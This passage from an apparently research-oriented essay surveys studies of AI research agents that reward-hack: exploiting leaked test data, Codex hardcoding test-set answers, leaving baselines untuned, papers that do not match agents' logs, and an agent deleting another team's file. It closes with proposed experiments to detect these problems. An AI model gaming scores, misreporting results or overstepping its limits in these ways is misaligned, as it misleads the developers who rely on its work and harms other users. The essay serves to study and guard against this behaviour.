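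Across seven agents, AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated customers, 72.5% on one where the training data contained near-copies of the test examples, and 16.3% on one where the labels were random and nothing could be learned. Six of the seven agents each showed that they had recognised the problem in at least 88% of their runs that both judges classed as hacking.

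The headline rate somewhat overstates the problem. If a company will keep serving the same customers, looking up their past spending is good modelling, and half of the runs had no instruction to avoid it. The other half had a clear warning against such leaks, and their rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

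Leaving a baseline untuned is a similar shortcut that takes less work, because an agent in BAITBENCH had to find the pattern and write code to use it. A written rule to tune baselines fairly may therefore do little by itself.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents reward-hacked without prompting in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrow ones. The agents did not set the pass marks for either kind of task.

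Agents given the same task can also behave very differently. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write a program that identifies verses of the Quran in speech transcripts. Each agent made three attempts, judged by a score it could not edit, and again had no baseline of its own. Codex's average error was 0.007 and Claude Code's was 0.078. But Codex had written between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into each program, many of them answers to individual test recordings, while Claude Code had written none.

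The researchers then added a hidden test set, told both agents about it, removed the correct answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, the experiment can't show which one mattered. On the hidden recordings, Codex's general algorithm identified and divided the verses slightly better than Claude Code's, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121. An agent that inflates its score may still have the better method, so a developer who finds a weak baseline should retune that baseline before discarding the agent's work.

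### Cheating rates of current models

The best newer models cheat much less on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the average share of runs in which an agent cheated across 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a highest rate of 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

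None of this measures whether agents weaken their research comparisons. According to Faisal, an agent cheats in these tests if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary. For example, one agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent that leaves a baseline at its default settings doesn't tamper with anything and may not cross any stated boundary. A model with a cheating rate of 0.8% could therefore regularly leave baselines at their default settings without Gray Swan counting it as cheating.

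The low rates are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that every capable agent takes every shortcut. They suggest that developers can train agents to avoid at least the kinds of cheating that developers can recognise. Whether this carries over to weak baselines depends partly on whether agents treat setting a weak baseline as cheating.

### What training and selection did to agents

Si and colleagues trained a model to propose research ideas, using the raw scores from real experiments as the reward. The researchers had fixed the baseline code and the evaluation in advance. When the task was to train a small language model, they gave every idea 25 minutes of training and rewarded the reciprocal of the final prediction error. Training on these rewards raised the average reward but not the best one. The idea-proposing model settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement, and its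 reasoning became shorter and less varied.

The simple ideas really did score better on average, so this wasn't cheating. But it shows that such training tends to reinforce simple, reliable ideas, because a complicated idea that fails half the time can get less reward on average than a simple one that nearly always works. When the reward is the margin over a baseline, comparing any method with an untuned baseline is one of the simplest and most reliable approaches. The study didn't offer that option, so it only suggests that training would reinforce it.

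The most hopeful result is in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Their system rewrites a research agent's code, tests each new version on a range of tasks and keeps it only if it beats the best version so far. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The rewrites changed only the code around the language model, which controls, for example, how the agent searches and what it remembers.

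The researchers then measured reward hacking on a type of task the system had never used for selection. Each agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one step of a model's computation on a graphics card. The agent saw how fast its kernel ran by itself, and the researchers checked how much of the speedup remained in a real training run. They fixed the reference kernels, so the agent couldn't gain by slowing down the baseline. The hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the last one. An agent that engineers had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%.

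The fall from 55% to 32% is a change from 21 to 12 of the 38 test cases, in a single line of descent. Some of those cases may also be honest kernels that didn't suit the larger program. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the fall. One rewrite added a reminder to every coding prompt that a hidden test would decide the final score.

Even so, the result shows that selecting hard on a score needn't increase hacking. This probably depends on who produces the score. Each agent worked towards a public score, but the system chose between agents using hidden scores that they couldn't see or influence, so an agent gained no advantage by only looking good in public. Rewarding an agent for its margin over its own baseline would remove this protection, because the agent would produce the number that decides its reward.

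### Finding a weak comparison in the record

If weak comparisons were easy to spot, the agent could keep control of its baseline and developers could penalise the bad ones. Luo and colleagues tested this for four other flaws. They collected 200 research projects for each flaw, half of which contained it, and asked a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to tell them apart. The model saw either the finished paper alone or the paper together with the logs and code:

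| Flaw | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with logs and code | Flawed projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

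The difference between 51% and 74% is good evidence for keeping the logs, but 74% is too low to justify automatic penalties. The auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten were flawed, it would correctly flag about 78 of 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270. Real audits may also be harder than this test, because the auditor knew which flaw to look for each time and many of the leaks and misused metrics had been inserted by hand, though a newer model might do better.

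The flags would still help a developer decide which baselines to retune. Suppose weak baselines are as common and as easy to spot as the flaws in this example, and the developer can retune only 100 of the 1,000. Choosing at random would find about ten weak baselines, while choosing from the flagged projects would find about 22.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also found that papers look better than the work behind them. Three agents wrote 117 computer science papers from little more than a topic, so they were largely free to choose their own comparisons. When reviewers saw only the papers, those by Claude Code scored about as well as the average human submission to a leading conference. Scores dropped sharply when AI reviewers could also inspect the agents' files. The paper did not match the files in 5% of cases for Codex and 77% for Kimi Code, so inspection is much more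 useful for some agents than for others. The study grouped the main failures into fabricated results, experiments too small to support their claims, and departures from the plan, with no separate category for weak baselines.

A reviewer can spot a weakened comparison from the paper alone if the agent describes its choices openly. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper found many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, including the hand-picked traits. But it rejected every draft, so it is unclear whether it would have recognised a good one. In the projects that Luo and colleagues examined, some papers never mentioned that the agent had swapped the dataset, so even a careful reader could not have detected the swap.

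An unequal tuning budget should be easier to find in the logs than most of these flaws, because a program can count the configurations tried for each method. Askarbekuly and colleagues found the memorised verses in a similar way, with a short script that counted six-digit numbers in the final code. The count required no judgement, and anyone could repeat it. A script could also list every competitor that the agent ran but left out of the paper.

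Counting wouldn't reveal a poor search range or a competitor that the agent never ran. The agent must also be unable to edit the record. Wen and colleagues stored their logs outside the agents' workspaces, though they did so to prevent accidental deletion rather than deceit.

Letting an agent set its own baseline therefore looks workable if someone inspects the logs and also retunes a share of the baselines. Inspection only adds the risk of a penalty for weakening the baseline, and every trial spent on the baseline still tends to lower the agent's reward.

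### What to expect from an agent trained on its own margin

These studies make it likely that such an agent would set weaker baselines, but they don't show how much weaker. Agents with no reward at stake made some careless comparisons and some very fair ones. When agents worked towards a score, many took shortcuts that could be mistaken for ordinary modelling. Two systems made their selections by the visible number even when better evidence favoured a different choice. A reward for the margin over the baseline would combine these conditions, and leaving the baseline untuned is an easier shortcut than any these studies tested.

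The effect may be smaller because the best current models rarely cheat in ways that Gray Swan can detect. A model that treats neglecting a baseline as dishonest might keep tuning its baselines properly for some time despite the reward. The effect would also be small if the agent already tuned its baselines consistently.

A fairly cheap experiment could test, without any training, whether selecting for large margins favors weak baselines. An agent would attempt each of 100 problems 16 times, setting its own baseline each time. For each problem, an independent team would then retune the baseline in the attempt with the largest margin and in another drawn at random from the same 16. If the standard deviation were 1 point for real advantages and 2 points for baseline weakness, as in the earlier example, the baselines in the selected attempts would be about 3.2 points weaker than average. If the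 two groups of baselines were equally strong, the worry about selection would be mostly unfounded for that agent.

Only training can show whether an agent learns to weaken its baselines further. The experiment proposed for under-tuning would measure this by rewarding one copy of an agent for beating its own baseline and another for beating an independent one. Adding a third copy would show whether inspection is enough to prevent the problem. This copy would set its own baseline and earn the same margin reward, but developers would inspect its logs, retune the suspicious baselines and a random sample of the rest, and penalize it for any margin that disappeared. If its baselines stayed as strong as those of the copy rewarded against an independent baseline, developers could reasonably let the agent keep setting its own baselines.

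Some of the test problems should have a known answer. The developers could give the agent an existing method under a new name and ask it only to compare this "new" method with the original. The true margin is then zero, so an average margin clearly above zero would have to come from how the agent set up the comparison.

Each version of the reward would need several training runs, because all the comparisons from one run share the habits the agent happened to learn in it. If the average weakness of the baselines varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then with three runs for each reward the team could detect only a difference of more than about 1 point, however many comparisons it retuned.
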